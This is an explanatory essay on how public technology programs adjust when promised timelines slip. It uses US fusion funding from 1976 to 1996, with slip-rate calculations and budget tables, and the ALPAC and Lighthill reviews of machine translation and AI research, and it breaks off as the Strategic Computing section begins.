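# How public technology programs adjust when industry timelines slip

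## Timelines, commitments and slippage: the terms and the cases

Governments often spend money, pass laws or set up offices because someone has told them that a technology will arrive by a certain date. The longest-running example is fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. The United States has funded research on it since 1951. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, a history written for the US Congress, traced how officials in the 1970s expected a demonstration reactor first in the mid-1990s, then in the late 1990s, then between 2005 and 2010, but nobody has built one. Governments have made similar commitments to quantum computers, driverless vehicles and artificial intelligence. When a date passes, officials can cut the commitment, move the date, pay in stages or carry on. Their choice depends a good deal on what they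 committed to and who gave them the date.

### Four kinds of commitment

A research budget is the easiest commitment to change. Legislators approve the money each year, so they can shrink a program without saying that the original date was wrong. The US fusion program and Strategic Computing, the Pentagon's AI program of the 1980s, both depended on yearly budgets of this kind.

Under a purchasing target, the government commits to buy or own a certain quantity of something by a certain year, as Congress did for unmanned Army vehicles. If the technology is late, there is nothing worth buying, and anyone who planned around it must keep the old equipment longer or accept something that does not quite work.

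A legal requirement on industry makes companies responsible for delivering by the deadline. A technology-forcing mandate requires something companies cannot yet supply at the required scale, because legislators want the deadline to make them solve the problem. If the companies fail, the government must either penalize them for not selling a product that isn't available or back down. Drafters therefore often include a waiver, which allows the government to lower or postpone the requirement under stated conditions.

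The fourth kind is a standing institution, with staff, a legal basis and a budget line. Examples include AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test and measure advanced AI systems, and many public compute programs, which give researchers access to large computers. An institution can outlast the forecast that led to its founding. It can also struggle if the technology arrives early, because founders who expected slow progress may have given it too few staff and too little authority.

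### Who makes the promise

Companies make the most conspicuous promises. In *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, Manheimer (2024), a critic of private fusion, lists several whose dates have passed. Helion predicted that by 2017 it would reach breakeven, the point at which a fusion reaction releases as much energy as it took to start. Lockheed promised in 2014 to have a small prototype reactor in five years. Firms make these promises mainly to investors, who lose first if a promise fails. Public money is at risk only once officials act on the promised date.

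Many of the famous fusion dates, however, came from inside government. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, published a plan to put fusion electricity on the grid by 2000. The planners made that date conditional on a sequence of test facilities being built on time (Dean, 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). Congress then made a demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century" a national goal in the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1980).

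Advisers with an interest in the field also make promises. A federal advisory committee, FPAC (1990), laid out a path by which laser fusion would reach ignition, a self-heating burn, before 2000 if an existing laser met its milestones. In the same report, the committee asked for money, warning that a weak US program, funded well below Europe's, would reduce the country's influence abroad.

The difference matters because legislators can discount a company's forecast as salesmanship, while a forecast from the government's own planners looks like expert advice. Yet the agency that supplies the forecast also writes the budget request that the date helps to justify, and may later assess its own progress. Forecasts also tend to lose their conditions, so "by 2000, if we build these machines on schedule" easily becomes "by 2000".

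### Slip and slip rate

Slip is the gap between the date first promised for a capability and the date it arrived or is now expected. The slip rate is the number of years the target date moved between two forecasts, divided by the number of years between those forecasts.

Suppose an agency announces in 2010 that a pilot plant will run in 2020, and in 2016 changes the date to 2023. The slip so far is three years. It happened over six years, so the slip rate is 0.5. The plant is now scheduled to open in seven years, but if the date keeps slipping by half a year every year, each year of waiting brings the opening only half a year closer, and the plant will open after fourteen years, in 2030. A plant scheduled to open in R years, with a steady slip rate r below 1, takes R/(1 − r) years to open. At a rate of 1, it never opens. This would be the rate if the agency had changed the date to 2026 in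 2016, because the plant would have been ten years away both times. Above 1, the scheduled wait grows each year.

Project managers chart the slip rate as the steepness of a line, with a milestone's forecast date on the vertical axis and the date of the forecast on the horizontal axis. In microTOOL's *What is a Milestone Trend Analysis?*, a software firm's guide to these charts, a flat line means that a milestone is holding and a rising line means delay.

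Real slip rates are less steady than the invented one. In 1967, by Rowberg's account, Congress's atomic energy committee expected fusion researchers to demonstrate scientific feasibility within ten or eleven years, in line with the program's own target. In 1979, scientists told Congress's auditors at the GAO that breakeven would come in the mid-1980s. If the two milestones are roughly the same, the date had moved about seven years in twelve, a slip rate near 0.6. At that rate, breakeven would have come in the early 1990s, but this was also too early. According to Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, no machine that confines its fuel with magnets has yet produced more fusion energy than it took to heat the fuel. The date for a demonstration plant slipped faster. The 1976 plan called for one to be running by 2000. In 1994, the American Institute of Physics reported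 that the Energy Department wanted one by 2025, a slip of 25 years in 18, or a rate of 1.4.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected estimates of how many years away fusion was from 45 publications dated 1986 to 2022 and fitted curves to them. Their curve for the first demonstration plant put it 19.3 years away three decades before the study, 28.3 two decades before, 27.8 one decade before, and 17.8 at the time of the study. These figures imply slip rates of 1.9 for the first decade, 0.95 for the second and zero for the third. Takeda and colleagues concluded that the old joke about fusion always being 30 years away no longer holds.

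The conclusion is stronger than the data support. The data include quotations of the joke "always 50 years away" as forecasts of 50 years, which builds in a slip rate of 1 because the distance in the joke never changes. Several of the latest entries repeat private companies' targets, so the recent slip rate of zero may reflect new forecasters arriving with early dates rather than old forecasters keeping theirs. A slip rate is most meaningful when the same body forecasts the same milestone twice. Only the curved fits were statistically significant.

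### Technical slip and funding slip

A date can move because the problem proved harder than expected (technical slip) or because the planned money never came (funding slip). More money may fix a funding slip, but after a technical slip it may only pay for a larger machine built on the wrong design.

US fusion shows both kinds of slippage. The GAO wrote in 1979 that earlier breakeven predictions had been too optimistic, and that trouble with certain designs had pushed researchers to other approaches and moved the milestones. These delays were technical and came while the fusion budget was growing fast. Congress had tended to respond to delays with more money. In 1974, for example, when officials postponed the demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, the atomic energy committee authorized more funding and told them to speed up. The missed date of 2000 is harder to classify,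 since Congress never provided the funds it had authorized to meet it.

Advanced fission reactors, which use something other than ordinary water as a coolant, are a clearer case of too little money, though not a pure one. In *A retrospective analysis of funding and focus in U.S. advanced fission innovation*, Abdulla and colleagues (2017) used freedom-of-information requests to reconstruct 18 years of budgets at the US Office of Nuclear Energy. The office had spent about $2 billion on advanced reactors and fuels, which by its own estimates was not enough to ready even one design for the market. It had also put most of its fuel money into one type of fuel, which most of the reactors it was exploring did not use. Abdulla and colleagues thought the sum would have been too small even for a well-run program, so bad management alone cannot explain the result.

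Claims that a timeline slipped for lack of funding need checking, because they suit the people who made the promise. Pesch (2019), in *Democracy versus innovation*, observes that when a technology fails, its promoters blame too little money, too much legislation or an unready public, and that nobody examines the promoters' credibility. A fair test is whether the forecaster named a sum in advance and whether the steps that were funded finished on time.

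### Why forecasts lean early

If forecasting errors were random, projects would finish early about as often as late. The best-known evidence that they do not comes from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's work on large construction projects. His *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) reports that road projects went over budget by an average of 20.4%, bridge and tunnel projects by 33.8%, and rail projects by 44.7%. He argues that poor data or crude models cannot explain these overruns, because such errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved, and the overruns did neither over 70 years.

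Flyvbjerg offers two explanations for overly optimistic forecasts. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to expect things to go better than experience warrants. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately shading a forecast to win approval. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) illustrates the second by quoting a consultant, who was told by an engineer that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had favored the first explanation, and he and Flyvbjerg debated the question in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. They later agreed that both operate, and that misrepresentation plays a larger role as the money and political pressure increase. National technology programs face a high level of such pressure.

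The evidence for the overruns is stronger than the evidence for either explanation. Flyvbjerg concedes that much of the experimental evidence for optimism bias comes from students doing simple laboratory tasks, and it is hard to prove from a wrong forecast that someone meant to mislead. His figures also concern the cost of building things that engineers already know how to build. Extending them to the arrival dates of new technologies is reasonable, but it is an inference. Selection can also favor early dates even when nobody lies, because an official who picks the most attractive of ten uncertain forecasts will usually pick one that is too early.

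Harro van Lente, a Dutch scholar of technology, explained why an early date is so hard to take back. In *Promising technology* (1993), he argued that promises turn into requirements, and used the worldwide race for high-definition television as one of his examples. Someone describes what a technology could do, others plan around that description, and before long anyone who holds back seems to be falling behind. In a passage that Nerlich (2017) quotes, van Lente and his co-authors describe expectations as building "mutually binding obligations". Joly and Le Renard (2021) likewise hold that promises make a new technology look like a necessity.

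In 1976, officials reported that a demonstration reactor would come later than planned. Congress's atomic energy committee treated the estimated date as a commitment, calling the slippage "unacceptable" and ordering the program back to its earlier date.

### The outside view

The standard correction is reference-class forecasting, which Flyvbjerg built on work by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project within it. This method makes almost no use of the new project's details, which are the source of the optimism.

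Kahneman's own example was a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. One of them, an expert in the field, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team went ahead anyway and finished eight years later, but the curriculum was hardly used. The failure rate matters as much as the delay, because planners who set a target date assume that the project will eventually succeed, as do those who leave failed projects out of the reference class.

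Britain's Department for Transport adopted the method for large projects in 2004. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that it is harder to apply to a technology that nobody has yet made work, because there may be no obvious class of past projects to compare it with. Fusion, for example, has no demonstration plants from which to take an average. But he also warns that planners are too quick to call their projects unique. NASA's leaders refused to call the Apollo moon program unique, and they raised their engineers' first cost estimate from $10 billion to $20 billion before asking Congress for the money. Apollo came in on budget. They argued, though, that the knowledge and technology for the job already existed, which is disputed for fusion.

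### The cases, and what they can support

The dated promises below come from fusion and advanced fission, where the record is longest.

| Who promised | What | By when | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic energy officials, 1967 | Scientific feasibility of fusion | 1977–78 | Magnetic machines still short of breakeven in 2026 | Rowberg; Rafelski and Steinmetz |
| US energy planners, 1976 | Demonstration fusion plant | 2000 | Not built; target 2025 by 1994 | Dean; AIP |
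| US advisory committee, 1990 | Laser-fusion ignition | Before 2000 | Fusion burn at the National Ignition Facility in 2022 | FPAC; Rafelski and Steinmetz |
| Tri Alpha (now TAE) | Commercial fusion reactor | 2015–2020 | Missed | Manheimer |
| General Fusion | Working fusion reactor | 2020 | Missed | Manheimer |
| Lockheed, 2014 | Prototype fusion reactor | 2019 | Missed | Manheimer |
| Helion, about 2014 | Fusion breakeven | 2017 | Missed | Manheimer |
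| US Office of Nuclear Energy | Advanced fission reactor | Mid-century | No design near ready in 2017 | Abdulla and colleagues |

Laser ignition is the only item in the table that has arrived, more than two decades late. The table cannot show how often technologies slip, because people remember missed dates and rarely write case studies about promises kept on time. Some of the people cited also take sides. Manheimer thinks that the fusion start-ups will all fail, while Rafelski and Steinmetz want money to move from large magnetic machines to other approaches. There is also no agreed way to build a fairer sample, and Gaillard and Hachana (2025), in *The rise and fall of promises*, note that methods for identifying and monitoring scientific promises remain scarce.

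The cases also lack controls, since there was no second, fully funded American fusion program to show whether full funding would have met the date. Budgets also moved for reasons that had little to do with the laboratory. In Rowberg's account, fusion money rose with the energy crisis of the 1970s, fell with oil prices in the 1980s, and fell again in 1995 when Congress wanted to rein in federal spending. He thinks the receding date mattered too, especially once officials began to speak of another 40 to 50 years. But a missed deadline and a budget cut a few years apart do not show that one caused the other, and with so few cases it is seldom possible to isolate the effect of either.

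## A deadline in law without the money: US fusion, 1976 to 1996

Congressional committees explain their budget decisions in printed reports. The reports on fusion begin in 1957, when the government declassified the program, and Rowberg reviewed four decades of them for his history. Together with the budget figures, they show which target date for fusion legislators had been given each time they set funding.

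### From ten years to fifty

Officials first gave Congress dates for scientific feasibility, which is roughly the same as breakeven. From the mid-1970s they gave dates for a demonstration reactor, a prototype power plant that engineers could scale up to commercial size, whether or not it could compete on price.

| Year of forecast | Who gave the date | Milestone | Date | Budget assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
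| 1967 | Atomic Energy Commission | Scientific feasibility | 1977–78 | – |
| 1971 | Atomic Energy Commission | Scientific feasibility | 1980 | "Adequate" |
| 1974 | Atomic Energy Commission | Demonstration reactor | Late 1990s | – |
| 1976 | ERDA officials | Demonstration reactor | 2005–2010 | The slower pace the administration preferred |
| 1976 | ERDA planners | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | Fast growth |
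| 1980 | Congress | Demonstration reactor | About 2000 | Doubling within seven years |
| 1984 | Department of Energy | Practical fusion power | 40 to 50 years off | – |
| 1990 | Department of Energy's advisers | Demonstration reactor | 2025 | $620 million a year by 1996 |

Until 1980, later dates brought more money. Congress also rewarded early dates, giving the Atomic Energy Commission more than it had asked for when it testified in 1971 that it could show feasibility by 1980. The two dates given in 1976 both came from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), and they differed mostly because of policy. ERDA had worked out how to build a demonstration reactor in the 1990s, but the administration chose to spend less and go slower.

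After 1980 the pattern reversed. In 1983 the House Appropriations Committee wrote that practical fusion power was a very long time away, even though feasibility seemed close. A year later it expressed concern that the Department of Energy was saying practical power was 40 to 50 years off. In 1989 it noted that the date was still receding. Congress named no target date between then and 2000, when Rowberg wrote.

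The demonstration reactor's slip rate was 1.4 between 1976 and 1994, but the whole delay came before 1991. In 1990 the Department of Energy adopted an advisory panel's target of 2025. The 1976 planners had aimed for 1998, so the target had moved 27 years in 14, a slip rate of 1.9, and the wait had grown from 22 years to 35. The department then kept the 2025 date until 1995, so the slip rate for those five years was zero on paper. Stephen Dean, who had led the 1976 planning, recalls in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that the 1990 panel assumed a budget of $620 million by fiscal 1996, but Congress provided $244 million.

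### A plan with prices attached

ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) offered officials five levels of spending, with a likely date for each. The planners warned that with steady research funding, a practical fusion power system "might never be built". Slowly growing budgets might produce a demonstration reactor early in the 21st century. "Aggressive" funding could produce one in the late 1990s, accelerated funding in the early to mid-1990s, and a maximum effort around 1990.

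The planners worked out the aggressive path in detail. It relied mainly on the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that holds hot fuel in place with magnets. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton would start up in 1981. An ignition test reactor would follow in the mid-1980s, an experimental reactor producing net electricity in the early 1990s, and the demonstration reactor in 1998.

Going slowly would save money each year but not overall, because a longer program meant paying laboratories to operate for longer. In 1978 dollars, the slower path would cost $16.2 billion, the aggressive one $15.5 billion and the accelerated one $14.8 billion. Only the maximum effort, at $20.1 billion, would cost more than the slower path.

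The schedule depended on technical results as well as money. The planners scheduled a technical assessment of the tokamak for 1979. If the results delayed the choice of the next machine until 1983, the demonstration reactor could slip to 2004 even with aggressive funding. The planners also wrote that the plan was not "a roadmap to be followed blindly".

### What the 1980 act required

Representative Mike McCormack of Washington introduced a bill to turn these projections into law. The Department of Energy opposed it as unrealistically ambitious, partly because it required a large engineering test facility by 1987, according to *Physics Today*'s *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980). A panel convened by the department under Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories agreed that the country was ready to explore fusion engineering but proposed a more modest machine, the Fusion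 Engineering Device. Congress then merged McCormack's bill with a Senate one and set a date of 1990 for the device, a date the department considered reasonable.

In *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980), President Jimmy Carter called the bill "a reasonable approach". He signed it on 7 October 1980, four weeks before he lost the presidential election.

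The *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* instructed the Secretary of Energy to begin design work that would ensure the engineering device was running by 1990. It set the date for the demonstration plant only as a national goal, and the Secretary had to start whatever activities he thought necessary to reach it. Congress attached no penalty to missing either date.

The act's commitment to funding was even weaker. Congress declared that a lack of funds, rather than technical barriers, was holding fusion back, and that speeding it up would require a 25 percent increase in each of fiscal 1982 and 1983 and a doubling of the budget within seven years. But these figures are in the act's findings, where Congress gives its reasons. The clause that authorizes spending covers only fiscal 1981 and leaves the amount to another law. Rowberg writes of the funds the act authorized to meet the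 2000 target, but strictly speaking it authorized none for any year after that first one. Dean describes the act as calling for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but the Department of Energy later told auditors that the $20 billion had appeared in the original House bill and not in the act.

Congress set firmer requirements for planning and review. The department had to submit a plan for a national fusion engineering center by July 1981 and a full program plan, with a five-year schedule and budget, by January 1982. An expert panel had to review the program at least every three years.

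### Less money, fewer machines

Two members of the House asked GAO, Congress's auditor, how the department was carrying out the law. GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983) compared the budgets the act implied with those the program received. The table below combines GAO's figures for 1982 and 1983 and its projection for 1988 with the 1988 request and appropriation from Rowberg.

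| Fiscal year | Implied by the act | President's request | Appropriation | Shortfall against the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $492.6 million | $460.0 million | $451.2 million | $41.4 million (8%) |
| 1983 | $615.8 million | $444.1 million | $466.1 million | $149.7 million (24%) |
| 1988 | $788.2 million | $345.6 million | $335.0 million | $453.2 million (57%) |

Most of the early shortfall came from the executive branch. For 1982, Carter's outgoing administration had requested $506.2 million, more than the act implied. Ronald Reagan's administration, which wanted to balance the federal budget, had the department lower the request. For 1983, the department itself asked the White House budget office for only $532.3 million. The White House cut this to $444.1 million, and Congress restored $22 million. Fusion still fared better than other energy research. In Reagan's first budget, the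 fusion request was $64 million higher than the previous year's, while the request for renewable energy fell by more than 60 percent.

The department responded by replacing both the Fusion Engineering Device and the demonstration plant with a single planned test reactor, intermediate in performance between the two, whose design it would choose after 1988. After that, the government would largely withdraw, leaving industry to build any demonstration plant and decide whether to commercialize fusion. But industry representatives told the auditors that companies would not commit money on a large scale until a prototype had shown that fusion could be commercial.

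Budget pressure also set back work that would have mattered later. The department stopped building a facility to test how materials withstand the neutrons from a fusion reactor. The head of its research office told the auditors that the facility could have gathered the necessary data in three to five years, while a smaller existing machine would need 500 to 2,000 years. Work on the mirror machine, a long tube with magnets at each end that was the main rival to the tokamak, fell at least three years behind. The department later shut down a large mirror facility, although Congress had wanted several designs to compete.

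The documents the act required were also late. In January 1982, four weeks after the program plan was due, the Energy Secretary wrote that the department had been unable to prepare it because budgets were uncertain and too small for the pace the act envisioned. He promised the plan by October, but in March 1983 the department and the White House were still reviewing a draft. The department postponed the engineering center. Its advisers on the Energy Research Advisory Board published the required expert review, *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion*, in 1986, six years after the act.

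GAO considered the program plan the most important of these documents because the department could have used it to justify its new strategy to Congress. The department replied that it had revised the program to fit the size of its budget, not the percentage of the act's funding figures it was receiving. The act's deadline was still law, but the department had stopped working to it and wrote that it would base its choice between the tokamak and the mirror machine on technical preparation rather than a set date.

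### A science program without a date

Fusion budgets fell for most of the next decade. By 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, was warning that the program could not meet its goals on the $340 million a year it was getting. Porro, in *Solitary Fusion Effort Too Costly, U.S. Told*, reported that officials saw international cooperation as the only way forward because the United States did not have the money to pursue fusion alone.

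The sharpest cut came in 1995. Rowberg puts the appropriation for fiscal 1996 at 40 percent below the department's request, but his budget table lists $244.1 million against a request of $366.1 million, a cut of one third. The House and Senate had each proposed cuts of close to 40 percent, which may explain the difference. Congress told the department to expect no growth, to concentrate on the science of plasma (the hot, electrically charged gas in which fusion happens), and to give more attention to alternatives to the tokamak.

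The department's advisory committee then drew up a program with no target date for a demonstration plant. According to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2025), the committee argued that basic science would cost less than developing a power plant and would fit the available budgets. The department renamed the program Fusion Energy Sciences and removed most of the industry members when it reconstituted the committee. It closed the Princeton reactor in 1997 and, on Congress's orders, left the international ITER project a year later. The program's budget moved from the government's energy account to its science account. In 1999 the White House's fusion budget examiner told a meeting of fusion supporters that his office would judge the program by its scientific excellence, as it judged high-energy physics.

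Dropping the deadline ended the quarrel over dates. The budget stopped falling and stayed between about $230 million and $250 million through fiscal 2000, and Rowberg found Congress satisfied. But the change came at the expense of engineering work. Dean called what remained of that work in 2004 "a skeleton of what it once was". Dean was an advocate for building reactors, but GAO found in 2025 that key technologies for a fusion plant were still immature. Nobody had yet demonstrated a large-scale breeding blanket, the part of a reactor that would make its own tritium fuel. In 2024 another office of the Energy Department was awarding about $30 million for research on reactor-wall materials, four decades after the department had halted its materials test facility.

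Congress changed the mission again in the Energy Act of 2020, which directed the department to tackle the obstacles to a cost-competitive fusion plant and to support an American fusion industry. From fiscal 2020 to 2023, the fusion program put only about 1.2 percent of its money into partnerships aimed directly at commercialization. Officials attributed this to the immaturity of the technology and said much of their other research would eventually help companies too. Congress authorized $415 million for payments to companies that reach agreed milestones, but had appropriated just over $86 million by fiscal 2024. The auditors again asked the department to finish its plans, this time with timelines and an explanation of how it would handle the risks it had identified.

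### Did the money fail first, or the date?

Supporters of fusion say that the 2000 date slipped because Congress and successive presidents did not pay for it. Dean argues that the act's provisions "were never implemented", and that one of the canceled machines would probably have achieved ignition by 2004. The budget record gives this a good deal of support. ERDA's planners had named their price in advance, so it is possible to check what the program received against it. Rowberg's price index allows the comparison in 1978 dollars:

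| Fiscal year | Aggressive path (reactor in 1998) | Slower path (early 21st century) | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $755 million | $403 million | About $320 million |
| 1983 | $715 million | $389 million | About $315 million |
| 1988 | $879 million | $572 million | About $190 million |

By 1988 the program was getting a third of the funding that even the slower path required. No one funded the plant that was due to open in 2000, and that is enough to explain why it didn't.

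Even with the money, the program might not have produced a plant. The best evidence is the Princeton reactor, the one large step toward a tokamak plant that Congress funded. ERDA's planners expected it to start in mid-1981, but it produced its first plasma in December 1982. In 1983 the department expected it to reach breakeven in 1986. When Rowberg wrote, three years after it closed, no large tokamak had produced more than about 0.6 of the energy used to heat its fuel. Tight operating budgets may have slowed the later experiments, but the reactor started late while the program's budget was near its peak.

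The cost of a demonstration plant was also uncertain. In 1979 the department told a House committee that it could have one running in 2000 for $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars. ERDA's aggressive path, estimated three years earlier, would have cost nearly $19 billion over the same period, also in 1981 dollars. The two estimates may not have covered the same machines, but a cost estimate that fell by more than a third in three years, before the first large machine had run, is a weak basis for saying what full funding would have achieved.

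The opposite explanation, that fusion lost its money because its date kept receding and oil became cheap, cannot account for the first shortfall but fits the mid-1980s much better. The Reagan administration trimmed the 1982 and 1983 budgets while researchers still expected breakeven within a few years, and before the department began giving estimates of 40 to 50 years. In 1984, the House Appropriations Committee complained about the new estimate and recommended cutting the fusion request by $64 million. The administration's request then fell from $483 million for 1985 to $333 million for 1987. After inflation, appropriations dropped by 37 percent between 1984 and 1988.

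Cheaper oil probably hurt fusion's budget more than the slipping timeline did. Delays in 1974 and 1976, when energy was scarce, led to larger budgets, while the delay of 1984, when oil prices were falling, led to cuts. The comparison is imperfect, because a wait of 40 to 50 years is harder to defend than one of 20 or 30. But later events support the same explanation. Rowberg predicted in 2000 that an energy shortage or alarm about climate change could revive support for fusion, and in 2022 the White House named fusion one of five priorities for reaching its 2050 climate target.

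The two explanations also reinforce each other. By the time the department told Congress that fusion was 40 to 50 years away, it had already canceled two reactors for lack of money. Legislators who took the estimate as a reason to spend less were partly reacting to the effects of earlier budgets.

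## Critical reviews and sudden cuts in AI research, 1966 to 1988

American fusion research lost its funding gradually, through annual budgets, but AI research has a reputation for losing funding suddenly, when a funder reads an unfavorable review or a skeptic takes over a budget. That reputation rests mainly on a 1966 report about machine translation in the United States, a 1973 report about AI in Britain, and cuts that the Pentagon's research agency began making in 1987.

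### The ALPAC report on machine translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed scientists and officials a computer that translated Russian into English. The program used 250 words and six rules, and its designers had written the sentences it translated. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind it, predicted that machine translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" in "five, perhaps three years", according to the Jamestown Post-Journal's *Electronic Brain Translates From Russian to English* (1954). Hutchins (2004), a historian of machine translation, found that other newspapers also mentioned how small the experiment was but still printed the forecast.

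The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for this research for about a decade. In October 1963 the NSF's director, acting for all three, asked the National Academy of Sciences to set up an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. The committee's report, *Language and Machines*, came out in November 1966.

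The committee held that an agency could pay for such research either because it was good science or because it would soon make translation cheaper or better. Most of the money had gone for the second reason, so the committee first asked whether the government was short of translation. It found a surplus of translators. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government translation office, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them a month. Some 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service, which had no requests for full-time translators. Scientists who relied heavily on Russian papers could learn to read them in 200 hours or less.

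The committee then compared machine translation with human translation. In one test, physics readers who used raw machine output worked 21 percent more slowly than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. When an editor corrected the output, readers were still 11 percent slower and their comprehension was 13 percent lower. The Air Force's system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, including editing, while the Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. The Air Force took 109 days on average to process a document, while the Service guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

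Some of the committee's other evidence was weaker. It printed recent machine translations of a Russian article on space biology beside the 1954 sentences and said that the 1954 sentences read better. Hutchins considers this a major flaw, because the 1954 program could handle only sentences its designers had prepared, while the newer systems were translating ordinary text. The committee also asked translators to correct machine output. Eight found this harder than translating, six about the same and eight easier, but the main report quotes at length one physicist who had hated it. The committee considered only what American officials and scientists needed from Russian, so its findings had little bearing on Canada or Europe.

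Supporters of machine translation also had complaints. Ross Macdonald, who ran the Georgetown project, told Nelson (1967), a reporter for *Science*, that the committee had never discussed the subject with his group. He also argued that it should have looked harder at places already using the technology. One was the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where 16 to 20 scientists regularly read unedited machine translations. They were satisfied because the service was much faster than human translation, though no cheaper.

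In 1954, Dostert predicted machine translation within three to five years. Thirteen years later, Macdonald, at the same university, predicted that freely usable machine translation would arrive within four or five years. The predicted date had moved back by about 13 years over those 13 years, a slip rate of 1.

ALPAC recommended that the government fund computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, and practical aids to human translators. Members of the National Academy feared that officials would take the report as a reason to stop everything, so Pierce added a statement proposing $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centers. But the NSF told researchers that it would not renew their machine translation grants, according to Roberts and Zarechnak (1974), in *Mechanical Translation*. Roberts had been ALPAC's executive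 secretary. The NSF alone was supporting nine groups in 1964, but by autumn 1970 the whole federal government was supporting five projects.

The machine translation projects that survived mostly had a customer or a determined leader. The Air Force replaced its IBM system with SYSTRAN, made by the company of Peter Toma, who had worked on the Georgetown project. Wayne State University continued its work until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the NSF paid no further attention to machine translation until it helped sponsor a conference in 1985. Other countries cut their programs or considered doing so, even though ALPAC had studied only American needs.

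Some people who thought ALPAC had been unfair did not regret the cut. Troike (1976), in *The Future of MT*, pointed out that scientists at Oak Ridge and at Euratom, the European nuclear research agency, had chosen machine translation over human translation. But he called the reduction "timely" because the existing programs had largely used up the available ideas.

### The Lighthill report in Britain

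AI researchers had made broader promises than machine translation researchers. In 1958 the American pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new mathematical theorem (Garvey 2018, *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*). By the early 1970s British researchers were asking for growing sums, and the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, wanted an overall view of the field before committing more money.

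Brian Flowers, the council's head, turned to Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor famous for his work on the flow of fluids, who had recently become interested in biology but had never worked in AI. Lighthill (1973) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that he agreed to describe how the subject looked to "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion, which he thought might help council members prepare to study specialist reports. ALPAC had compared costs and drawn on reading tests, but Lighthill relied on published papers, letters and conversations. *Artificial Intelligence* lists about 50 people whose work or advice he had used, including John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, and Donald Michie, who led research on intelligent robots at Edinburgh.

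Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines for practical tasks such as reading characters, recognizing speech and guiding missiles. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, which he called "building robots," was supposed to connect the other two. He thought A and C were worthwhile, though disappointing, and likely to merge with the subjects they served. He saw little value in B, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single field.

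Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plays chess or plans a robot's route has to search through possible sequences of moves, and their number multiplies with every added step. Methods that work on a toy problem can therefore fail on a slightly larger one, and a faster computer helps very little. In his view, programs had avoided this problem only when their designers built in a lot of knowledge about the specific task. He also counted machine translation among the field's worst disappointments.

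The council published Lighthill's survey with comments by four other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, defended category B as the basic research on which the rest depended. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought AI's real value lay in explaining human thought, and proposed the name "cognitive science" for that work. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, was closer to Lighthill and disliked the label "artificial intelligence". Michie objected strongly. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature* that February, described the field's goal as a systematic theory of intelligence wherever it occurs. If that was a proper scientific goal, Lighthill had left it out of his categories.

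McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* makes a similar objection. It argues that researchers could study problem solving for its own sake, apart from practical machines and brains, and that they had known about the combinatorial explosion from the start and had spent much of their effort on ways around it. Lighthill was right that nobody had a general solution, and his critics were right that this was as much a reason for research as a reason to stop. They disagreed about how long a funder should wait, and Lighthill's two months of reading could not settle that. McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory later debated Lighthill on television.

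After the report, British AI research continued at only a few universities, chiefly Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. The size of the cut is harder to establish than in the American case because the best-known accounts describe which groups lost funding but not how much. Government money returned in 1983 with the Alvey program, which was partly a response to a new Japanese computing project. Garvey puts the program at $500 million.

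### Strategic Computing and its dated applications

In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year, $500 million effort to build new computers and AI software. The project also revived government enthusiasm for AI in the United States. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that it could make Japan the world's leading industrial power. Garvey argues that this threat won support for AI as promises had in the 1950s, and that it was largely empty because the Japanese had no plans for commercial products. Feigenbaum also had a personal interest, since he was the leading advocate of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, and the Japanese had loosely based their project on them.

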